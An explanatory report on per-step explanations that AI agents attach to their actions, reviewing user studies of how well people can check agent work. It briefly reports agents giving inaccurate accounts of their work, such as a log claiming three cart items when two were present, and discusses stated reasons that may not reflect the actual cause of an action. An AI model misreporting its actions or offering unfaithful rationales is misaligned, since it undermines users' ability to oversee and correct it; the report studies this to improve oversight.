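# Per-Step Explanations of AI Agents' Actions and Whether Users Can Check Them

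## What a per-step explanation is and what judging one involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through web pages, editing files or writing spreadsheet formulas. Many agents attach a per-step explanation to each step, which is a short text that describes what the agent did and sometimes why. A step is one action, or a small group of actions, that the user sees as a unit. The explanations are usually meant for oversight, so that the person who set the task can read them during or after the work and object if something has gone wrong. Most are static, meaning that the agent writes the text before anyone reads it and the text does not change in response to questions.

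This arrangement gives a person real oversight only if reading the explanations helps them judge the agent's work better. This is a narrower question than whether people like having the explanations, and researchers have to measure it differently.

### The agent loop and the trace

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes the loop as three phases that blend together, which are gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model receives what each tool returns and uses it to choose the next action.

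Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a page for software developers, gives a short example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent closes with the message "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." A user who sees only that message learns the outcome but nothing about the edit. A larger job, such as restructuring a module and updating its tests, takes dozens of tool calls, according to the same page. Because each result shapes the next action, nobody can list the steps beforehand.

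In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) define a web-browsing agent's run as a sequence of steps, each written as (o, r, a, u): the observation o is the state of the page as the agent receives it; the reasoning r is a text about what has happened and what to do next; the action a is something like a click on a particular element; and u is the address of the page where the action took place. In 96 runs, they marked by hand the steps that a person would need in order to trace or verify the answer. The runs averaged 12.26 steps, and only about a quarter of all steps were marked. The rest were scrolling, loading home pages, blocked pages, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

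The full record of a run (actions, stated reasons, screenshots, results) is called its trace. How much of the trace the user sees varies. Magentic-UI, an experimental browsing agent from Microsoft, shows most of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which tested the agent with users, describes the display. The agent first shows a plan that breaks the task into proposed steps. As it works, it adds a line of text for each action, and many of these lines link to a screenshot taken at that moment. The user can collapse groups of actions into summaries. The run ends with a final answer.

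Other products show users different information. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine agents that operate a screen as a person would, and sorts the design choices their makers faced. It separates the description of an action from the agent's reasoning about it, and both from the preview of the next step, the overall plan and the running status. So an agent can show what it is doing without showing why. *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, a 2026 paper on agent interfaces, argues that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps than users can review, which may discourage them from overseeing it at all. Text that looks like the model's private reasoning may also be an edited version. According to Anthropic, the "thinking" text that developers receive from Claude models is a summary and never the raw chain of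 thought, which is the working text the model generates before it answers.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent, built as a Microsoft Excel add-in, that pauses at every step and continues only when the user clicks. The explanation for one step began "Insert IFERROR month-over-month profit growth formula", and the add-in highlighted all the cells the step affected. IFERROR is a spreadsheet function that substitutes a value wherever a calculation fails, for instance where a growth rate would require dividing by zero. A reader who knows this can tell from those few words and the highlighting what kind of formula was inserted and where. The reader would still have to judge whether a substitute value was a good idea in this spreadsheet.

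### Four questions about a step

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what people want to know while an agent works: what it is doing, why it made a decision, which tools it used and with what inputs, where to intervene, and whether they can undo an action. For someone who has to judge a step, "was that right?" can mean any of four things:

1. What did the agent do?
2. Did it carry the action out correctly?
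3. Was the action the right choice for this user's goal?
4. Did the stated reason actually produce the action?

Even the simplest of these questions, what the agent did, can have a false answer on the screen. In one of the Magentic-UI sessions, a participant was ordering a pizza with some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, because the log itself was wrong. Verification here means finding out whether an action or answer is correct without relying on what the agent says, which in this case meant looking at the cart.

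A case from Zhang and colleagues shows that the other questions can have different answers. The task was to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit for a student on the website Apartments.com. The agent switched on the site's student filter, sorted the results from the lowest price up, and returned an address. It filtered and sorted correctly, but the answer was wrong because it had searched in Highland Park, a separate small city that Detroit almost entirely surrounds. A user who checked only the filter and the sorting would have missed the error in how the agent carried out the search.

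Now suppose the agent had searched in Detroit. Even if it applied the student filter correctly, whether the filter was the right choice would depend on what the user wanted. Someone looking for housing meant for students would want it, but a student looking for the lowest rent in the city would not, since it could exclude a cheaper ordinary apartment. The user did not specify which they wanted, so the agent made an assumption by applying the filter. Checking that the filter took effect will not reveal that assumption. The user has to realise that there was a choice, and a description of the action is not enough for that. They need a rationale, meaning the reasons for choosing one action over the available alternatives.

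Agents do not reliably point out the tradeoffs they choose. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a Claude Code feature, off by default, in which a second AI process rereads the conversation during longer tasks and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff the agent chose without mentioning it. Anthropic's decision to build this feature suggests that it expects the agent's ordinary messages to leave out some of these choices.

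The last thing to judge is the stated reason. Suppose the agent had said it applied the filter "because the user is a student". That may well be true, but the model may instead have switched the filter on because the page displayed it prominently, and produced the sentence about the student afterwards. The sentence would read the same either way. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the action, whether or not it sounds convincing. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, accordingly puts reasons that an agent expresses in words on one tier of transparency, and reasons derived from inspecting the model's internal mechanism on a higher one. Users get reasons in words, and they cannot test from a trace whether those reasons are faithful, because that takes experiments on the model.

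A step can be good even if the reason given for it is unfaithful. The filter could be just what the user wanted even if the agent invented the reason for it. The harm comes when the user treats the reason as evidence that this step was sound or that the agent will act on the same consideration next time.

### How studies measure checking

A typical study gives participants a task, an agent's output and some form of the trace, and asks whether the output is correct. The researchers already know the answer. The two most important measures are the share of errors found, which is the proportion of wrong outputs that participants recognised as wrong, and the share of correct work accepted, which is the proportion of right outputs that they accepted. Overreliance means accepting the agent's work when it is wrong, so its rate is 100% minus the share of errors found. Rejecting correct work is also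 a mistake, because the user must then do the work again.

Papers often report a single accuracy figure that blends the two. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, A the share of correct work accepted and E the share of errors found, then

accuracy = c × A + (1 − c) × E.

If seven of ten outputs are correct, a user who accepts all ten without looking scores 70% (c = 0.7, A = 1, E = 0) but finds no errors. Another user checks the outputs, catches two of the three wrong ones, and wrongly flags two of the seven correct ones. This user also scores 70%.

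| User | Wrong outputs rejected (of 3) | Correct outputs accepted (of 7) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 7 | 70% |
| Checks, with some false alarms | 2 | 5 | 70% |
| Rejects everything | 3 | 0 | 30% |

If the first user had a better agent, one that is right nine times in ten, the score would rise to 90% even though the user still checked nothing. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the outputs were wrong. Zhang and colleagues used four right answers and four wrong ones, so accepting everything would have scored 50%. Their participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than noticing an error. With an ordinary chat display, source links and the list of the agent's steps, they scored 75.0% overall, with 89.3% where the agent had been right and 60.7% where it had been wrong. Participants therefore still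 submitted a wrong answer in about four out of ten of the cases where checking mattered.

Time is the simplest of the other measures and the easiest to misread, because nobody is faster than the user who accepts everything. For their main comparison of times, Zhang and colleagues counted only the 88 trials out of 112 in which the participant submitted a correct answer. (They repeated the analysis on all 112 and got nearly the same effect.)

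Confidence is participants' rating of how sure they are of their own judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for this rating directly after participants judged the output, on a scale from 1 ("Not at all confident") to 7 ("Extremely confident"). The rating is most useful when researchers report it separately for right and wrong judgements. A display helps people if it makes them more confident when they are right, but if it raises their confidence equally when they are wrong, they lose doubt that could have warned them of a mistake.

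Self-reported understanding is measured with questionnaires. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns an older type of agent, which chooses its actions from explicitly programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. Its participants read about a robot making pancakes and rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision." The rating does not depend on whether the participant's idea of the decision is correct. Sabouri and colleagues also used a questionnaire, but they additionally asked participants to explain aloud what the agent had done and why, and counted the mentions of procedures, mechanisms, formulas, errors and particular cells. This can identify people who only feel informed, but it would miss someone who describes a formula in detail without noticing that it is the wrong one.

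These ratings are kept separate from accuracy because an explanation can improve them without containing any information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations, whatever their quality, raise satisfaction compared with no explanation. They tested this with a program that taught chess tactics. When a learner made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended a better one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", which told them nothing new because they already knew that the program recommended the best move. A third group got the recommendation with sentences like "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which a learner can use again. All three groups then solved test puzzles. The researchers report that the results support their argument,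 but describe the work as unfinished. A study that measured only satisfaction, and compared the empty sentences only with no explanation, could have judged them a success.

Studies of agents have found something similar. In a study by Sabouri and colleagues, 16 participants rated a step-by-step spreadsheet agent as easier to follow than one that delivered a finished sheet with a summary, but they completed about the same share of the task requirements with each (53% and 50%). When Zhang and colleagues gave 14 participants live copies of the pages the agent had relied on, average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size. Samples this small could easily miss a real improvement, so neither result proves that the displays failed to help people judge. But only the ratings clearly improved,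 so a study that collected nothing else would have reported that the displays worked.

All of this scoring also requires an answer that is right for everybody. Zhang and colleagues left out open-ended tasks that had no single verifiable answer, which is sensible for counting mistakes. As a result, the accuracy figures mostly concern whether the agent carried out a task correctly. It is much harder to score whether a user can tell that a student filter was wrong for them when it would have been right for somebody else.

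## What a short explanation says and what it leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to total a column of sales. Of the column's 100 rows, 60 hold figures averaging 50 and 40 are blank. The agent fills each blank with the average and attaches the note "Filled missing values so totals are complete." The total comes to 5,000, but it would have been 3,000 if the agent had counted the blanks as zero.

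With v for the value that the agent puts in each blank cell,

total = 60 × 50 + 40 × v = 3,000 + 40v.

Recorded sales account for 3,000 of the total, and the rest depends on the agent's choice of v. Whether 50 was a good choice depends on why the cells are blank. If the shop was closed on those days, zero is right, and the agent has added 2,000 in sales that never happened. If some branches have not sent in their figures, zero is too low and the average is a fair estimate, provided those branches sell about as much as the rest. The note is true in either case, and a user could agree with every word of it without knowing that two-fifths of the total is an estimate.

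### Six kinds of content

An explanation of a step can cover the action, its purpose, the alternatives the agent rejected, the assumptions it made, the evidence it used, and how uncertain it is. For the blank cells these would be:

| Content | For this step | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the action | Entered 50 in 40 blank cells | Partly (no value, no number of cells) |
| Purpose | To make the totals complete | Yes |
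| Alternatives rejected | Enter zero, leave the cells blank, ask the user | No |
| Assumptions | The blank rows had sales, about as large as the recorded ones | No |
| Evidence | The 60 recorded figures average 50; nothing in the sheet explains the blanks | No |
| Uncertainty | The true total could be as low as 3,000 | No |

The description and purpose are enough for a user who wants to follow the work, but judging it also requires the alternatives, assumptions, evidence and uncertainty. Listing the alternatives shows the user that the agent had a choice. The assumptions are often the easiest part to check, because the user may know things that the agent could not. For example, an owner who knows that the shop closes on Sundays would immediately reject "the blank rows had sales." The evidence gives the user something to check besides the agent's word, and a statement of uncertainty helps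 them decide which steps to check.

Real notes often stop at about the same point. "Insert IFERROR month-over-month profit growth formula", from the spreadsheet add-in described earlier, only describes the action. "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now" adds a piece of evidence but does not mention how else the agent might have fixed the bug. These two examples do not show how common the omission is, but people who watch agents work have complained that the agents did not explain alternatives.

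### Why this rather than that

Research on human explanation would predict this complaint. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on a survey of more than 250 publications to review work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. The first finding he lists is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, usually the thing they had expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the one that did not the foil.

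People who ask why something happened often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the asker wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

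The right explanation of the same decision can change with what the user expected instead. Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders using a simplified table of their features. If it labels a picture as a fly and a user asks why the animal is not a spider, the program should point to its six legs, because spiders have eight. That answer is useless to someone who expected a beetle, because beetles also have six legs. The program should instead point to the animal's five eyes, because beetles have two in the table. For someone who expected a bee, it should point out that the animal has no stinger.

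Lipton calls the rule behind these cases the "Difference Condition". An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. A reason that would have applied equally to Q doesn't explain why P happened instead.

The spreadsheet note fails this condition for the user who matters most, the one surprised by 5,000. The agent's stated purpose, complete totals, explains why it filled the cells instead of leaving them empty. But zeros would also have given complete totals, so the purpose doesn't explain why the agent chose 50 over 0, which is what this user is asking. Users can test any per-step explanation the same way, by substituting an alternative action and checking whether the stated reason still holds. If it does, it doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over the other.

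Philosophers disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that some why-questions come from plain curiosity and have no hidden foil. *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, by Shan, describes a wider dispute about science, in which some hold that every explanation is contrastive, others hold that none genuinely is, and compatibilists treat the disagreement as one about language. The dispute matters little for checking an agent, because judging a choice means comparing it with other options, whichever theory is correct. A user who is only curious may be content with a plain account of what the agent is doing.

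Miller's review also explains that leaving things out is normal, because people hardly ever want all the causes of an event. The psychologist Denis Hilton mapped a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events and 30 causes in it, all relevant. Anyone retelling the accident picks one or two with a listener in mind. For example, we say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and don't mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, because everyone knows about it and it is there at every launch.

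In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly already knew about George's character, and others about the circumstances of the fight. Participants cited whatever they thought their partner didn't know. This follows the ordinary conversational norm that a speaker should give as much information as the other person needs and no more. Speakers can do this because they have some idea of who is listening.

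### Writing for a reader who has not asked yet

An agent that writes a static explanation must make this selection before anyone asks a question. Miller notes that people are good at inferring the foil, the alternative a questioner has in mind, from language and tone. The agent must guess the reader's foil from the user's instruction and perhaps some earlier messages. The note about missing values reasonably answers a question this user did not have.

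One way to avoid guessing would be to cover every alternative. Lipton considered reading a bare "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", and showed that a proper answer would then have to give all the causes of P. Listing the foils one by one is no shorter. Suppose a step contains m separate decisions with k options each, and the agent spends one sentence on every option it rejected. That takes

m × (k − 1) sentences.

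In the sales sheet, the agent had to decide which cells counted as missing, what to put in them and whether to mark them as estimates. With four options for each decision, the note grows to nine sentences. A run of 12 steps, about the average for browsing runs in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, would need 108 sentences. This is only enough if the agent can defend each decision separately. If the best value for a blank depends on which cells count as blank, the agent has to compare whole combinations, and a single step has 4³ − 1 = 63 alternatives.

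A longer explanation takes more time to read and can also make people give less weight to the useful information in it. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which people predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme, as if the useful fact now counted for less. The effect disappeared when participants heard that the information had been picked at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are being told things for a reason. A long list of alternatives that no sensible person would have chosen could likewise make users give less weight to the one that matters. Miller also warns that an agent that explains every decision unprompted may become more distracting as the user learns how it behaves.

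But shortening an explanation also has drawbacks. In a study that Miller reports, Kulesza and colleagues varied whether explanations of song recommendations were sound, meaning correct as far as they went, and complete, meaning that they covered all the causes. Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the system but took more effort. People liked the sound but incomplete ones least and asked for clarification more often. "Filled missing values so totals are complete" is a sound but incomplete explanation.

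The remaining option is to guess the foil more accurately. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default, so a program that diagnoses glaucoma would compare the patient with a typical person who doesn't have it. But readers of the spreadsheet differ over what is normal. A bookkeeper may expect a blank to count as zero, while a statistician may expect an estimate. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues for a foil that represents the decision-maker's own reasoning, whereas some existing methods use the nearest category in the program's decision tree. The personal foil is the right target, but it requires predicting how this person would have reasoned. That should be easier for a decision that thousands of people face than for one company's sales sheet.

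The agent does not have to guess the foil when the user asks "why 50 and not zero?", because the question supplies it. The question also shows which part of the work the user has not understood. The answer can be short because it only has to cover the difference between the two options, but the agent still has to work out a true answer.

### Explanations with nothing in them

The note about the blanks at least contains some information, but psychologists have also studied reasons that contain none. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) called such reasons "placebic" information in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. In their best-known experiment, a stranger approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard an empty reason that applies to anyone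 at a copier ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the stranger had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as big if the stranger had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

Langer and her co-authors concluded that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to a favour when they are given a reason, and pay attention to what the reason is only when complying takes some effort.

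Popular accounts usually leave out the results for big favours, and the results for small favours are weaker than they look. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) recalculates the results and finds that across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so the result could easily be chance. For small favours alone, the gain was 33 points with a standard error of 14. The evidence that the empty reason works better for small favours than for big ones is a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

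Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes, strangers at copying machines gave different reasons for asking to go first. Fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. The two studies that reused Langer's requests did not reproduce her result. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication. In it, the empty reason worked, with an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but the researchers had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications found smaller effects. Heino's team also ran a trial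 in which 280 students received text messages reminding them to wear a motion sensor. Opening the messages with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", made no detectable difference to how long the students wore it.

An empty reason may get people to agree when agreeing takes little effort, but the evidence for this is thin. Approving an agent's step with one click does take little effort. But giving way to a stranger is different from judging whether work is correct, and people may not extend the same courtesy to a machine. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises earlier experiments with automated systems, which had conflicting results. In one, empty explanations raised trust in a nutrition app as much as real ones did. In another, they raised trust only when participants believed that the explanation came from a human.

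The chess experiment described earlier, by Shymanski and colleagues, tested what people learn from empty explanations. The participants were online workers in the United States who knew the rules of chess, and they saw recommended moves alone, with an empty sentence or with an informative one. The researchers wrote all the sentences themselves. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles without help, all built on two tactics, the fork and the pin. The score for a puzzle was

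score = 1 / √(moves × seconds),

so a flawless two-move solution in 50 seconds earned 0.100, and one in 30 seconds earned 0.129.

| Group | People in the test analysis | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The group with empty explanations did well during practice, but its performance fell by about a fifth once the help stopped. On the test, the group with informative explanations did significantly better than the group with empty ones (p = 0.024), but not clearly better than the group with none. The analysis excludes 163 of the 371 test attempts because people abandoned them, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes.

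Satisfaction did not differ detectably between any of the groups, so the researchers' data do not support their argument about satisfaction, although their abstract presents it as confirmed. They suspect that the display partly explains the lack of a difference, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people. The ratings showed no sign that participants preferred the sentences that taught them something.

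*Beyond Satisfaction* repeats the comparison with 189 people, 63 in each group, who had to choose the best age for someone to start drawing a US Social Security pension. An empty explanation read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The informative version cited the person's long lifespan, which makes it worth waiting for larger monthly payments. On the test, people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Only the difference between the informative and empty groups was statistically clear on this measure, although the informative group earned higher accuracy bonuses than either of the others. The two explanation groups were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and people given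 empty explanations were again no more satisfied than those given none.

Both experiments measured whether people learned a rule they could use later, which is easier to arrange than a test of whether they can catch a bad recommendation. The recommendations were always right, and each puzzle had only one correct solution, so a participant who read about the fork never had to consider whether another move was better.

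Outside such puzzles, that question arises again even when the explanation is informative. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) examines explanations that language models write for their own chess moves. Such an explanation can use the right terms and fit the move without giving any reason to choose that move over better legal ones. The paper therefore recommends testing whether explanations help distinguish between plausible alternatives, as well as whether they agree with the answer. For example, a user can verify "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", an informative sentence from the chess experiment, by looking at the board, but the sentence may be true in a position where another move gives checkmate.

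## Studies of people following an agent as it works

People who watch an agent work have the same problem as the reader of those chess explanations. The text fits the action but gives no reason to choose that action over another. Sabouri and colleagues heard this complaint when eight people tried an early version of their spreadsheet agent, the one that wrote the IFERROR description quoted earlier. Each participant had 15 minutes to work out, with the agent's help, the cost of keeping a food warehouse stocked, followed by a 15-minute interview.

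The participants liked the descriptions and said the division into steps made checking easier. But they often could not tell from a description why the agent had done one thing and not another. One objected that when there were several options, the agent did not explain "why it chose that [specific] option". Three of the eight wanted to ask follow-up questions.

Participants also complained that the highlighting of affected cells showed which values had changed but not how the agent had calculated them, and that clicking through a large range of cells to find out was impractical. Five people hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict how the correction would affect later steps. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" because they were often unsure what to look at critically. This is a problem for any design that relies on users asking questions, since they may not know what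 to ask.

Cheng and colleagues heard similar wishes from 20 employees of a large technology company. The participants thought they were instructing a web agent, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. In some tasks, the researcher deliberately picked a wrong option or got stuck in a loop. One participant did not want to be told that "there's only one button and I'm clicking on it", but wanted to see the reasoning wherever the agent had to make a decision. Another wanted the agent to point out the path it had not taken, so they would know how far to back up after a mistake. Both studies are evidence of what people ask for, but neither measured whether they would catch more errors if they got it.

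### The Pista system

Sabouri and colleagues then built a fuller version called Pista. It runs in a panel beside the spreadsheet and pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, and when the agent makes a decision that affects later steps, such as summarising the data in a pivot table instead of with formulas. Pista groups all the smaller operations behind such a change into one step. Participants in the first study had found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to interpret.

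At each pause, the panel explains what the agent did and why. It also shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it writes to. If the agent used SUMIF, which adds up the cells that meet a condition, the user can check one formula instead of spot-checking hundreds of results. The user can ask about the step with an Ask button, and Pista suggests questions below the explanation.

An Edit button lets the user correct just that step, in ordinary language. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can switch between the two and compare results.

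Before it starts, Pista also shows its plan and an editable list of decisions that the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. The shop owner from the earlier example, whose blank rows were days when the shop was closed, could have asked for zeros in those rows at this point.

### Pista against a plain agent

Sabouri and colleagues tested Pista with 16 people aged 21 to 31. Twelve were graduate students, and the other four worked in financial analytics. Each person did one task with Pista and another with a plain version of the same agent, which changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. One task was to calculate prices from a list of products, and the other was to weight revenue by probability and remove duplicate entries. Each task had five requirements, and a financial analyst confirmed that the two were equally difficult.

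| Measure | Pista | Plain agent | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 | None |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | None |
| Coded segments in participants' accounts of the work | 4.38 | 2.94 | 0.015 |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 | Below 0.001 (for 2.19) |
| Words per prompt | 12.90 | 27.63 | Below 0.001 |

With 16 sessions of five requirements in each condition, the success rates equal about 42 of 80 requirements with Pista and 40 of 80 without it. Scores varied too much between people for this difference to show whether Pista helped or hurt. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives the difference of 0.03 a standard error of about 0.13, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 20 percentage points to a gain of nearly 30.

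The count of detected issues was 34 with Pista and 28 without it, but it includes issues that the tool itself pointed out as well as those that participants found. The paper also does not report how many mistakes the agent made, so the share detected is unknown. The count with Pista could be higher because there were more mistakes to detect.

The clearest result is that participants gave fuller accounts of the agent's work after using Pista, with more about the procedure, the mechanism and the formulas. People who had used the plain agent talked mainly about its errors. Pista's users had just read a description of every step, so their fuller accounts may partly reflect what they remembered of the text.

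The study provides limited evidence about the explanations. Ten of the 16 participants (62%) used them, typically once in a session, compared with 15 who used the branches. The panel displayed an explanation at every pause, so it is unclear what counted as using one. It is also unclear how often participants asked questions, because the table of feature use has no row for them and the text reports only that roughly half the participants or fewer used the suggested questions.

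The paper reports some results inconsistently. One passage gives an average of 3.18 prompts per session with Pista and another gives 2.19, with the significance test reported alongside the lower number. The paper also reports that prompts were shorter with Pista, but one passage applies this to all prompts and another only to those typed into the Edit box, with the same test statistic for both. The chart of participants' ratings covers 15 people, although the study had 16. These discrepancies don't affect the success rates, but the claim that Pista saved effort is less certain than its p-values suggest.

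Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. Their comparison can't establish this. The plain agent lacked Pista's pauses, explanations, visible formulas, questions, local edits, branches and list of decisions, and any of these could have produced the fuller accounts. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers would have needed a version of Pista that lacked only the explanations, and to isolate the effect of questioning, a version that lacked only the Ask button.

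They also write that participants caught errors which a review afterwards would have missed. The evidence is participants' own statements. One said that the walkthrough had drawn attention to a decision about conditional formatting that they would not have thought to verify. That is believable, but nobody in the study reviewed finished work with good tools, such as a list of the formulas the agent had inserted. Studies of finished runs, like the one by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, are more direct evidence about reviewing work afterwards.

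Participants trusted Pista more because they could inspect each step, and the researchers take this as a sign of well-founded trust. One participant kept checking by hand and still came to trust it more. Another said that because they trusted Pista more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and called this a big deal for real use. More trust is well founded only if the work is good enough to justify it, and the spreadsheets made with Pista met about half of the requirements, about the same as the other spreadsheets in the study.

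### Plans that look right

Sabouri and colleagues cite a larger experiment, on agents that announce their steps in advance, as one reason to let users check every step. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. All the services were simulated.

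The experiment varied two kinds of user involvement across four groups of 60 to 64 people. Half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the others had to accept it as it was. Within each half, some could approve, correct or replace each action before the agent carried it out, while for the others the agent ran by itself.

The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions, and the share of their runs that had a correct outcome.

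| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the correct plans 87% of the time. In the notation introduced earlier, the share of correct work accepted (A) is 0.87 and the share of errors found (E) is 0.14. Half the plans were correct, so

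accuracy = 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.14 ≈ 0.51.

People who approved 87% of the plans without reading them would have scored 0.50. The 64 people who saw the same plans but could intervene in the actions did no better. They trusted 89% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones.

This scoring is somewhat harsh, because participants were asked about the outcome but scored on the plan. The flawed plan for the credit card task led to a correct payment 78% of the time, so trusting it was not foolish. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, and participants who trusted it were scored as good judges, although the agent then carried it out wrongly in nearly every run. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because 89% of participants trusted the plan and every automatic run failed.

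The user in that task wanted two exchanges, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. The plan's wording was fine, so only a reader who remembered the one-action rule from the tutorial could see that it would fail. Judging an agent's plan can therefore require knowing how the agent turns the plan into actions, and few users of commercial agents know that.

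Letting people edit the plan helped a little here. Between 10% and 13% of those who could edit it ended up with both exchanges, compared with none of the others. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but they deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times. Fixing the currency plan required splitting a step.

Editing also made correct plans worse. The three plans that started out correct fell from 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 on the researchers' five-point scale. In the alarm task, the share of correct outcomes dropped from 95% to 75% when the agent then ran by itself, and from 89% to 82% when users supervised its actions.

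Supervising the actions was more useful, at least for the trip to Japan. The user had specified the dates, the sights and a maximum hotel price, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that did not match. When the agent ran automatically, it booked a correct trip in 6% of cases with the original plan and 3% with an edited one. When users could stop it at each action, these figures rose to 23% and 22%. Users could spot the mismatch without technical knowledge by comparing the itinerary with the instructions, yet more than three-quarters of those who could correct it still ended up with the wrong trip.

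Across all six tasks, 54% of outcomes were correct when users had no involvement and 56% when they were involved at both stages. The results supported none of the four hypotheses, which predicted that each kind of involvement would lead to better-placed trust and better outcomes. He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible, because they were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

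That explanation fits, but the experiment did not test it, since every plan was about equally polished. Every group also saw a plan, so the results can't show whether reading one is better than reading nothing. And the plans listed the agent's intended actions without giving reasons or alternatives. A newer model would write fewer flawed plans, which would raise the share of correct outcomes but would not by itself help readers spot the remaining flawed ones. User involvement has worked better with other systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three, including Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone.

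### Wrong directions with a telltale reason

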